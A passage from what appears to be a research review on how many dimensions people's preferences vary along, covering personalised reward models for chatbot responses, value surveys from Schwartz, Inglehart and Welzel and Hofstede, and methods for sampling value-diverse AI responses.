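The angle between two people's fitted directions is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions were 68 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.37), yet their scores for the difference between two responses correlated at 0.92, and both predicted the second half's choices almost equally well. Many directions in the embedding can rank responses in nearly the same way, so a count of dimensions based on angles alone would be too high.

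The dataset mattered far more than the individual. In a separate fit, the shared direction from Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of held-out choices in that dataset. The shared direction from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of the same choices, fewer than the original reward model did. The two datasets differ in their responses as well as their participants, so the 10.7-point gap isn't all due to disagreement between people.

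### How large a difference could the method find?

Finding no effect means little if the method could not have detected one, so Eldagla and colleagues created artificial people with known preferences. They chose concepts that overlapped less than their original eleven, such as formatting or creativity, and gave each artificial person a set of liked and disliked concepts. All the artificial people judged the same responses, and they disagreed about which was better in 37% of distinct pairs.

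In one test, a single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while personal directions predicted 91%. Over four runs, a person's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's. The same comparison had shown no difference on PRISM.

But these artificial preferences were unusually easy to find. The artificial people never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs about which they were nearly indifferent. The method also predicted 89% of choices with one basis function. One function can only separate people who want more of something from people who want less of it, so the artificial people must have disagreed mostly along a single dimension.

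The second test used PRISM's real responses. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding, divided participants into two groups and gave the groups opposite preferences along that direction. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, so this much data is enough to find a sharp division between two groups.

However, the researchers planted a very large preference, half the median distance between two responses' embeddings. If real differences were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a pair would typically differ along any one direction by only 1/64 of the median distance, and the planted signal would be 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less even, so the ratio could be much lower for some directions. The only other strength they tested was eight times larger. These tests make a strong, simple split in PRISM unlikely,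 but they don't rule out several weak ones.

### Paragraphs or lists

Movva and colleagues did find a difference between people in Community Alignment, by testing one named feature at a time. They used a random-slopes model, which lets a feature's effect vary from person to person:

$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{ju}\,z_j + \gamma\,\ell), \qquad \beta_{ju} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

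As in the earlier analysis, z_j is the difference between the responses on feature j, and ℓ is their difference in length. β_j is the average effect of feature j, and τ_j is the standard deviation of that effect across people. If everyone cared equally about feature j, τ_j would be zero.

People varied most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42. The feature with the second-most variation was similar: whether people who asked for a draft wanted finished prose or an outline. Its τ was 0.22, so the variance for paragraphs was nearly four times as great.

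Most people preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If that figure is the share of the fitted normal distribution above zero, the average effect is about −0.38. Many of the 18% would then prefer paragraphs only slightly, and much of the variation would be in how strongly people prefer lists.

Accounting for this difference improved predictions slightly. Movva and colleagues first fitted a shared model to the participants who contributed the fewest choices. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs and lists, starting from the average and using up to 16 of the person's conversations. AUC on the remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain.

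### How both results can hold

The two analyses of Community Alignment seem to conflict, but a real difference between people can have very little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose two responses differ clearly in format in one pair out of five, and the 18% choose paragraphs in 56% of those pairs. A shared model that always predicts lists is right about these people 44% of the time, and a perfectly personalised model is right 56% of the time. Averaged over everyone and all pairs, the improvement is

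$$0.18 \times 0.2 \times 12 \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Accuracy varied by about 0.2 points across Eldagla and colleagues' runs, so if a method captured half of this improvement, its gain would be hard to distinguish from zero. The real improvement could be smaller, because other features often decide which response wins.

The two studies also used different measures, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy changes only when a model predicts a different winner. AUC can also rise when the model becomes more confident about some choices than others. If someone likes lists more than most people do, a personal weight on lists rarely changes the predicted winner, but it can correctly make the model more confident when one response has a list.

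The number of quantities to estimate also matters. Movva and colleagues already knew which feature to personalise, so they had to estimate only one number per person. Eldagla and colleagues had to estimate the basis functions and each person's weights together, and errors in unhelpful weights could cancel out the benefit of a useful one. The loss of accuracy for new people with only five choices fits this explanation.

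Community Alignment provides good evidence that people disagree about format, and weaker evidence for other axes of disagreement. A model that always writes lists could annoy the same people every day even if its average accuracy fell by only a fraction of a point.

### Individuals and age groups

People in Prolific's HUMAINE data also differ in stable ways, but these differences barely help predict which chatbot they will prefer. The best predictors mostly used measurements of the conversation and were right about 66% of the time. Giving a language model a person's past explanations for their choices changed its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

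People were more consistent in their patterns of judgement, meaning which of the four specific ratings agreed with their overall verdict. Most people didn't stick to one pattern, but among the 9,681 with at least two comparisons, someone who had shown a pattern once was 2.7 times as likely to show it again as would be expected by chance. For example, if a pattern made up 7% of all votes, someone who had shown it once would repeat it about 19% of the time.

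Some of this consistency may come from how people use the tie button. Adding a person's past votes raised the AUC for predicting whether they would declare a tie from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Two people who want the same thing from a chatbot and agree about which one is slightly better can still vote differently if one of them declares ties more readily.

Prolific also found that demographics were barely associated with patterns of judgement. The association was about 0.05 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1, so knowing someone's age or ethnicity barely helps predict their style. Prolific reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but that figure refers to how much people wrote in optional comments.

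Yet Petrova and colleagues found that a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Small differences between individuals can produce this result when thousands of people vote. Suppose people under 35 choose chatbot A over B 55% of the time, and people over 55 do so 45% of the time. Age then explains 1% of the variance in choices, and guessing each person's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time. But A would rank above B in the younger group and below it in the older group. With 2,000 votes from each group, the ten-point gap would be more than six times its standard error.

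Many of the 28 chatbots were also close together, so a small change in votes could move one of them several places. Chance would cause some movement between age groups, but it should also affect ethnic and political groups, whose average shifts were only about half as large. Most of the additional movement between age groups is therefore probably real.

Participants chose their own topics, so a chatbot could do better among younger people because it is good at the things they ask about, rather than because their tastes differ from older people's. The rankings also don't reflect disagreements that cancel out within an age group, so they cannot show how many dimensions people differ along.

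### Few choices and one set of embeddings

PRISM has too little data about each person to identify the individuals for whom personalisation helped. In Eldagla and colleagues' analysis, the median participant had 15 held-out pairs. The 15,754 pairs from all 1,029 people are enough to measure average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but for the median participant the standard error is about 12 points.

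It is also hard to learn a preference from so few pairs. Suppose someone prefers informal answers 60% of the time. If all 15 pairs contained one formal and one informal answer, the person would still have about a 21% chance of choosing the formal one more often. With only three such pairs, the chance would be about 35%. A model can reduce these errors by assuming that each person is close to average, but it will then also underestimate real differences between people.

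Community Alignment has much more data per person, so its null result is stronger. But it still depends on embeddings from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. That model was trained to predict a single score for everyone, so its embeddings may represent shared quality better than individual taste. Lee and colleagues provide a partial check, since they trained all the layers of a different language model. Their gain of 1.7 points on PRISM is consistent with some personal differences, but not with large ones that their method could easily find.

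Reward Basis Decomposition also gives each person a single direction that applies to every prompt. It could therefore miss a taste for jokes that depends on the topic, even with perfect embeddings and hundreds of choices. It would also miss any preference that can't be measured from the response pairs.

It is also unclear how much variation in personal preferences remains to be found. People may choose differently when they see the same two responses on different days, and no model of stable preferences could predict such changes. Prolific says the third of choices its models fail to predict could contain personal preferences or this inconsistency. Separating the two would require asking the same people to judge the same conversations again, which Prolific has not yet done.

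## How many dimensions do surveys of human values find?

Psychologists and political scientists used surveys about life in general to count the ways people differ long before chatbots existed. The announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which plots countries by their people's answers, states that human belief systems "boil down" to two dimensions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten values, or 19 in a later version of his theory. These counts conflict less than they seem to, because the map describes how countries' averages differ, while Schwartz's theory describes the goals that individuals weigh against each other.

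### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from what individuals need biologically, what people need to cooperate, and what groups need to survive. The table sorts nine of the ten into four broader groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
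| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (respect for customs and religion) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

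Schwartz arranges the values in a circle according to how easily people can pursue them together. Achievement is next to power because seeking success often goes with seeking status, and it is far from benevolence because seeking success can get in the way of helping others. Going around the circle, the values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, and universalism. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence.

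Researchers in 18 countries checked whether the list was complete by adding questions about locally important values they thought might be missing. Each added question correlated as expected with one of the existing ten values, and no eleventh value appeared. This is reasonable evidence that the circle has no large gaps. But one or two added questions were unlikely to form a separate value, just as a single question about data security could not form a separate factor in the trust questionnaires.

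### How researchers find the circle

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, about 65% of them students. Each of the questionnaire's 57 statements describes what matters to a person, such as caring for nature, and respondents mark how similar that person is to them.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often centre the answers by subtracting each person's own average. Suppose one person rates stimulation, security and tradition at 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them at 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both have scores of +1, 0 and −1, so they have the same priorities. But centring also creates some negative correlation between values, because a person can't be above their own average on everything. If ten unrelated scores have equal variance, their average correlation after centring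 is −1/9, or about −0.11.

Schwartz and colleagues used centred answers to compare the importance of values and to correlate values with other measures. They used the original answers for multidimensional scaling, the method that produces the circle. Skipping the centring makes little difference there, because a general tendency to give high ratings adds about the same amount to the covariance of every pair of statements and leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

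Multidimensional scaling turns the answers into a map. The program measures how strongly the answers to each pair of statements rise and fall together, then places a point on a plane for each statement. It moves the points until statements with similar patterns of answers are close together and those with opposing patterns are far apart. In the usual version, only the order of the distances has to match the data. The remaining misfit is called stress:

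$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}},$$

where d is the distance between two points on the map and d̂ is the nearest distance that would put all the pairs in the right order.

The main map had a stress of 0.19, so it accounted for 1 − 0.19², or 96%, of the dissimilarity between statements, not of the variance in people's answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because points spread evenly over a disc would account for 82% even if every pair were equally dissimilar.

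The researchers then drew boundaries on the map by hand to see whether the statements for each value had their own region. They had started the program from the positions their theory predicted, which could have favoured the theory, but a standard starting layout gave very similar results. The four broad groups appeared in all 15 samples, but in every sample benevolence and universalism had swapped places compared with the predicted order.

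### Why a flat map can hold ten values

A two-dimensional map of ten values reproduces only the order of the similarities between them. There would be only two values if a person's position on the two axes determined all ten scores, but the map does not require that.

Suppose ten values are evenly spaced around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the correlation between any two depends on the angle θ between them:

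$$\text{corr} = 0.5\cos\theta.$$

Neighbouring values then correlate at 0.40 and opposite ones at −0.50. Arranging the values in a circle puts every pair in the right order, so the stress is exactly zero. Yet PCA gives two eigenvalues of 3.0 and eight of 0.5, so the first two components explain only 60% of the variance and the effective rank is 6.8.

Noise could make up some of the other 40%. In Schwartz and colleagues' samples, Cronbach's alpha for the ten values averaged 0.75, which suggests that about a quarter of the variance in each score was noise. In the example, the axes explain half of each value's variance. If noise accounts for another quarter, the remaining quarter would be specific to that value. Someone could then really care more about tradition than their position on the two axes predicts.

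The boundaries between values are partly a matter of choice. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which people can divide into a few named colours or many. Even with ten named values, the boundaries aren't obvious. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people independently read short Russian texts and picked the main value in each from Schwartz's ten. The two people agreed on 62.4% of the texts. They probably disagreed on some texts because those texts expressed two values.

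### From ten values to nineteen

When Schwartz introduced the ten values in 1992, he described the division into ten as arbitrary. The 2012 version divides the same circle of values more finely. For example, it splits self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and security into personal and societal security. It also adds humility and face (protecting one's public image).

The finer divisions can matter for prediction. In a reanalysis of earlier data, Schwartz and colleagues found that freedom of thought accounted for the whole link between self-direction and openness, a personality trait. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who valued societal security tended to expect harm from immigration. Valuing personal security did not help predict this expectation when both kinds of security were in the same model, though it might still have correlated with it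 by itself. A single measure combining the two would have hidden this difference.

The researchers tested the 19 values with confirmatory factor analysis. Among people who answered on a six-point scale, their first model had a comparative fit index of 0.869, below the 0.90 they considered acceptable. After they dropped nine statements and moved one to another value, the index rose to 0.915. Among people who used an 11-point scale, it rose from 0.843 to 0.892. The researchers chose these changes using the same data, so the higher figures are somewhat inflated. On the maps, at least 17 of the 19 values had distinct regions in 80% of the samples.

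These results are good evidence that people distinguish more than ten values, but not that 19 is the final number. Health is one candidate for a twentieth value. It did not fit reliably with either kind of security, and its position varied between countries.

Later studies with larger samples mostly support the finer list. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people and found that a revised questionnaire reliably measured 15 of the values in the vast majority of cultural groups, and two more in most. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied 9,590 people in China and found that the questionnaire consistently measured all 19 values and the four broad groups of values.

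Schwartz and colleagues say researchers can use 19 values, ten, four or two, depending on their purpose. A study of attitudes to immigration might need to measure both kinds of security separately, while a broad comparison of young and old people might need only the two axes.

Other questionnaires divide values differently. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compared Schwartz's 19 values with a rival theory's 18 specific values, which are combined into six types. The similarity between 18 and 19 is a coincidence, since each of the 18 is measured with one question and each of Schwartz's 19 with three.

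### Two dimensions between countries

The World Values Survey and its European counterpart have asked representative samples about religion, politics, family and work since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used national averages of the answers to describe two dimensions along which countries differ (*Changing Mass Priorities*, 2010). The first, traditional versus secular-rational values, contrasts religious societies that emphasise authority with more secular ones. The second, survival versus self-expression values, contrasts an emphasis on economic and physical security with an emphasis on tolerance, participation and personal choice.

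The standard analysis uses five questions for each dimension:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational:** the importance of God, obedience and religious faith as things to teach a child, abortion, national pride, and respect for authority.
- **Survival versus self-expression:** priority for security over self-expression, happiness, signing petitions, homosexuality, and trust in other people.

The two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variance between countries on these ten indicators. If each dimension's five indicators correlate equally with one another and not at all with the other five, they must correlate at about 0.63 to reach 70%, since (1 + 4 × 0.63)/5 ≈ 0.70. National averages often correlate this strongly, but individuals' answers to single survey questions rarely do.

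Countries' positions are also very stable, with scores on the two dimensions correlating at 0.92 and 0.95 between successive waves of the surveys. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) used national income, the structure of the workforce, years of communist rule and cultural heritage to predict where 64 countries would fall on the map, including 12 that had never taken part before. On average, a circle containing both a country's predicted and actual positions would cover less than 2% of the map. Researchers have since placed chatbots' answers on the same map.

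Inglehart and Welzel argue that differences between countries are far larger than differences within them. For example, most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians. But even groups whose averages are one standard deviation apart overlap. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the lower group will score above a random person from the higher group 24% of the time. With a gap of two standard deviations, this falls to 8%.

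They also point out that university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans. Because this comparison is also between averages, it means that education explains less than nationality does, but not that Americans with the same education have similar values.

### What averaging over a country does

Averaging answers by country removes the differences between people in the same country, so values can appear to have far fewer dimensions across countries than across individuals. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people in each country ten questions, and national wealth shifts the answers to all ten in the same direction. Wealth accounts for 10% of the variance in each answer. The other 90% is personal and unrelated from one question to the next, so within each country the questions measure ten separate attitudes.

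Averaging 1,000 answers cuts the personal variance from 0.9 to 0.0009. The variance due to wealth stays at 0.1, so the correlation between two national averages is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.0009} \approx 0.99.$$

| What the analyst compares | Correlation between questions | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| People in one country | 0 | 10% |
| People from all countries | 0.10 | 19% |
| National averages | 0.99 | 99% |

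An analyst who saw only the country averages would find one dimension and might conclude that religious people are also distrustful and unhappy. But within any one country, none of these answers would help predict the others.

Inglehart and Oyserman (2004), in *Individualism, Autonomy and Self-Expression*, report that factor analyses of individuals' answers produce the same two dimensions as analyses of national averages, so the dimensions are not just a product of averaging. But the 70% share applies only to differences between countries, so individual differences that averaging removes cannot lower it.

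Critics have accused Inglehart and Welzel of the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals. They reply that averaging is legitimate, as when economists calculate income per head, and that the error lies only in applying the result at the wrong level. They are right about this, and their own question is about countries, mainly why some become democracies. But country averages can't show how two people in the same country differ.

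In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the answers of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into scores on Schwartz's ten values, then grouped people with similar scores. They describe five types of people and find that countries differ mainly in how common each type is. The largest type, with 37.1% of people, scores high on stimulation and self-direction. Another, with 24.4%, scores low on all ten values, which could partly reflect a habit of giving low ratings. The five types could differ along anywhere from one to four dimensions.

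Averaging over people doesn't always reduce the number of dimensions. Schwartz uses two axes for individuals but three dimensions, each with opposite ends, for national cultures (*Schwartz Value Theory*, 2015). Values that individuals have to trade off against each other need not be opposites for a whole society.

### Counts that changed with the questions and the people

Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures is an early example of how much the number of dimensions can change. He collected surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and his 1980 factor analysis of averages from 40 countries produced three factors. Hofstede split one of them into individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power, because he considered them different ideas. The other two factors were uncertainty avoidance and masculinity versus femininity, so he ended up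 with four dimensions.

Hofstede's fifth dimension came from a questionnaire that Michael Bond and his colleagues based on Chinese ideas, because they thought Western researchers might have missed values that mattered in China. They gave it to students in more than 20 countries. One of the factors they found matched none of Hofstede's first four, and he added a version of it as long-term orientation. In 2010, he added a sixth dimension, indulgence versus restraint, which Michael Minkov had found in the World Values Survey.

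Minkov later reduced the six dimensions to two. Using new data from 56 countries, he kept a revised form of individualism and replaced long-term orientation with a related contrast between flexibility and "monumentalism", meaning pride in a fixed and consistent self. He argued that some of the other dimensions were not coherent when researchers measured them again outside IBM. The count had risen from three to four by judgement and then to six with new questions, before it fell to two with new questions and new samples.

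Some of the competing dimensions overlap. Inglehart and Oyserman compared national scores for Hofstede's individualism, Schwartz's autonomy (an emphasis on people's own ideas and feelings over group traditions) and self-expression values. The three correlated at 0.62 to 0.70, and a single factor accounted for 78% of their variance. But at a correlation of 0.66, the middle of that range, one measure explains only 44% of the variance in another, so one country can rank above another on individualism and below it on self-expression.

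Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, has changed in a similar way. It originally had five foundations of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first widely used questionnaire drew much of its data from volunteers on an English-language website. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and others introduced a new questionnaire, based on data from 25 populations, that divides fairness into equality (people should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they deserve), making six foundations. Someone who wants equal pay and someone who wants pay to match performance could both have scored high on the old fairness scale. A separate proposal had already added a different sixth foundation, liberty.

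The count also depends on whether the analyst groups statements or people. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements, based on Schwartz's 19 values, into nine levels of priority, then grouped the people who had sorted them similarly. They found three shared viewpoints: one about protecting others, one about civic decency, and one about liberty and accountability. Of the 35 people, 22 mainly represented the first viewpoint. A sample this small would probably miss a viewpoint that one person in fifty holds.

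### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparing values across countries requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questions work the same way in each country. With a starting level, τ, added to the factor model, a person's answer is

$$x = \tau + \lambda \xi + \delta,$$

where ξ is the underlying value, and λ and δ are the loading and the noise as before. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same values in every country. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how a value relates to other things. Scalar invariance means that the starting levels are equal too, which researchers need in order to compare averages.

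For example, a statement about following rules might sound reasonable in one country's language and servile in another's. If this raises answers in the first country by half a point, people there will seem to value conformity more, even if the two countries have identical values.

Schwartz's scales have often failed the stricter tests. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, studies of a 21-question version in the European Social Survey had to merge several neighbouring pairs of values and could separate only seven. Metric invariance held for these seven, but scalar invariance did not, so comparing national averages may not be meaningful.

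The fall from ten values to seven may reflect the length of the questionnaire rather than how many values Europeans have. The number of values researchers could separate rose roughly in line with the number of questions. The short questionnaire had about three questions for each of the seven values, and Schwartz and colleagues separated 19 values using 48 questions, or about 2.5 for each.

Measuring more values can also make invariance harder to test. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* tested the 19 values one at a time, with three questions for each. A one-factor model of three questions always fits perfectly, because it estimates six numbers (three loadings and three noise terms) from six others (three variances and three correlations). So the study could test whether loadings and starting levels were equal across regions, but not whether the three questions belonged to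 one value.

Inglehart and Welzel argue that different surveys give nearly the same results. The share of people who never attend religious services correlated at 0.97 between the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey across 22 societies. Average life satisfaction correlated at 0.94 between the World Values Survey and the Gallup World Poll across 97 countries. These correlations remove much of the concern about random error, but the surveys could still share differences in meaning, because a word with a stronger meaning in one language would shift the answers in every survey that used it. The argument is therefore more convincing for questions about behaviour, such as attending services, than for those about trust or happiness.

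A failure of scalar invariance can also affect how many dimensions researchers find between countries. If a few questions sound harsher in one group of languages, national averages on those questions will be correlated and may form a dimension, even if people's values don't differ. Comparisons within one language avoid this problem.

### Does choosing the questions decide the dimensions?

Researchers can find only the dimensions their questions cover, and they can make a dimension look more important by asking more questions about it. Suppose someone added five questions on a third topic to Inglehart and Welzel's ten, and the new questions were highly correlated with each other but uncorrelated with the original ten. The original two dimensions would then account for 47% of the variance instead of 70%, even though nothing about the countries had changed.

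The published shares follow this pattern. Inglehart and Welzel report that the two dimensions account for over 70% of the variance between countries in the ten indicators, and accounted for over half in an earlier analysis of more than 20 variables. They argue that the dimensions are robust because the same two reappeared in later waves and when 23 countries were added. Many questions outside the ten also correlate with the dimensions. For example, the belief that men make better political leaders than women correlates at 0.86 with survival values. So the two dimensions are real and cover many questions, but the survey can't show that they are the only important ones.

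The ten questions also don't all measure values. The happiness question, for example, is about how someone's life is going, not what they want from it. Including it may be reasonable in a measure of how countries develop, but it makes the survival versus self-expression dimension harder to interpret as a difference in what people value.

Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, replies to critics who thought he had reduced all values to a contrast between materialist priorities (economic and physical security) and postmaterialist ones (self-expression and quality of life). He says that human values are obviously multidimensional and that he never claimed this dimension was the only one. He also agrees that rotating the axes can split materialist values into concerns about the economy and concerns about order and crime. He thinks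 the choice between the two versions depends on the theory a researcher wants to test.

The format of the questions also affects the results. Inglehart has people rank goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting free speech, because people who rate each goal separately tend to say that all of them are important. But in a ranking, moving one goal up pushes another down. If people ranked four goals at random, the average correlation between the goals would be −0.33. The format therefore creates some of the opposition between materialist and postmaterialist goals, but it doesn't explain why people who put fighting rising prices first also tend to put maintaining order ahead of free speech.

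### What the axes predict

Inglehart and Welzel found that countries' self-expression values correlated at 0.85 with a measure of effective democracy. After adjusting for how democratic each country had been in the mid-1980s, they also found that values in 1990 accounted for 52% of the variation in how much more or less democratic countries later became. Part of the link between self-expression values and political participation is built in, however, because one of the five questions that define the dimension is about willingness to sign a petition.

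For individuals, Schwartz's circle makes the more precise prediction that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested this on more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey, using their agreement with the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism, and negatively with conformity and tradition. Two axes are enough to summarise correlations that follow a smooth curve around the circle.

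Behaviour fits the circle less well. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they acted in matching ways. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to behaviour, but conformity, security, benevolence and achievement only weakly. They suggest this is partly because social pressure often leads people to act politely or help their friends whatever their priorities. Tradition and conformity point in nearly the same direction on the circle, so a person's position on the two axes could not explain why tradition predicts behaviour so much better than conformity does.

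## Do the values found in surveys show up in choices between AI responses?

Values could affect what people want from a chatbot. For example, a religious person who asks for help with grief might want an answer that mentions faith, while a secular person might not. When researchers offer responses that express different values, people differ in which ones they choose. But people's stated priorities have so far been poor predictors of which response they pick.

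### Responses written to differ in values

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions matter in everyday chatbot use. They first ran a small study of about 200 people in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged prepared responses and also wrote the ones they would have liked. The researchers considered four value dimensions, including individualism and views on gender roles, and found that Inglehart and Welzel's two best distinguished people's preferences.

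The polling company YouGov then recruited a representative sample of 3,000 adults in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each. All four came from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and one was its ordinary answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model to vary its answers along a value dimension, then picked one from each end and a balanced one. For about 70% of the prompts, they used one of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions.

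On one dimension, a traditional response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. The other dimension ran from 0 for survival values to 1 for self-expression values. A person's position on each dimension was the average score of the responses they chose, leaving out the ordinary answers. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell into each of the four quadrants.

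The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, although Inglehart and Welzel had found them by comparing countries. The prompts may be the reason. The World Values Survey asks about God and abortion, on which national averages are far apart, but a request for productivity tips rarely involves either subject.

Some of the spread within countries is chance. Each participant saw about seven prompts for each dimension. If someone picked at random among the three prepared responses, their expected score would be 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. People choosing at random would therefore also cluster in the middle and appear in all four quadrants. A better test of stable values would be whether people who chose traditional responses for half of the prompts also chose them for the other half.

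### How much of the variation did the models cover?

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. In English, every model's scores were almost entirely in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% had chosen responses that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's answers. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

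The 41% is hard to interpret because people's scores are noisy. If the lowest model scores were exactly in the middle of both dimensions, the models would cover only about 35% of random choosers. Each model's score is also an average over all the prompts, so it is less noisy than a person's, which makes the models look more alike than people.

A second measure avoids this problem because it doesn't use people's scores. Developers usually collect preference data by sampling a few responses independently and asking someone to choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably raise these percentages.

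### Why similar responses hide a value

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and it offers two answers that are equally good apart from their religious content. If d is the difference in religious content and v is how strongly the person wants it, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(v\,d).$$

If both answers are secular, d is zero and the probability is 50% for any value of v. The preference is then not measurable in Movva and colleagues' sense, and collecting more choices between such answers would not help.

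Small differences are nearly as bad. When choices are close to even, the standard error of an estimate of v from n choices is about

$$\frac{2}{d\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 choices, the standard error is 0.2 if d is 1 and 2 if d is 0.1, so a researcher would need 100 times as many choices to make up for a difference one-tenth as large. An analysis of such data may find few dimensions because the chatbots wrote similar answers, even if the people choosing had very different values.

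### Asking for several different answers at once

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They used a single prompt that told the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". When the model writes all four responses together, it can make the later ones differ from the earlier ones, which it can't do when it writes each one separately.

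The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt didn't mention either value. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, a rate of 15% for sets of four would mean about 4% per response, and a developer would need about 23 independently sampled responses for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one.

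The researchers next tested whether models could learn values from the more varied responses. They paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the original responses from PRISM's 21 chatbots, and negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o simulated a person who always chose the response closest to one value, such as tradition. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models by four methods. Three methods changed the models' parameters, and the fourth only put examples in the prompt.

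GPT-4o also judged whether the adapted models expressed the value better than the originals did. With independent samples, even from 21 chatbots, the models with changed parameters won only slightly more often than chance. With negatively correlated samples from one model, they won around 70–90% of the time. The improvement covered all four values, including the secular-rational and self-expression values that ordinary responses already favoured. This is plausible because a model can't learn to prefer secular answers if every answer in the set is secular.

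GPT-4o made some mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 86% of test pairs for one dimension and 78% for the other. But it judged all three sets, so its mistakes probably don't explain such a large gap between them. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of which responses to compare can prevent a model from learning a value, but it doesn't show how much real people's choices depend on that value, because GPT-4o simulated a person who cared about nothing else.

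### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset. Its 233,319 comparisons came from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary response. Some opening prompts were the same for many people, and annotators wrote the others themselves. They explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

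| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | 0 | 2,582 |

The shared prompts let researchers separate differences in taste from differences in what people ask about. But personal weights did not improve Eldagla and colleagues' predictions on this dataset, and the largest individual difference that Movva and colleagues found was about paragraphs and lists, not values. Researchers can detect value preferences by writing responses that express different values, but these preferences may still be weak or vary between prompts.

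### Do stated priorities predict choices?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provides a more direct test, because participants filled in a survey before they talked to any chatbot. They used sliders to rate how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, safe, creative and so on, and described their own values in a few sentences. They then had conversations about values, controversial subjects or anything they liked. Up to four chatbots answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100.

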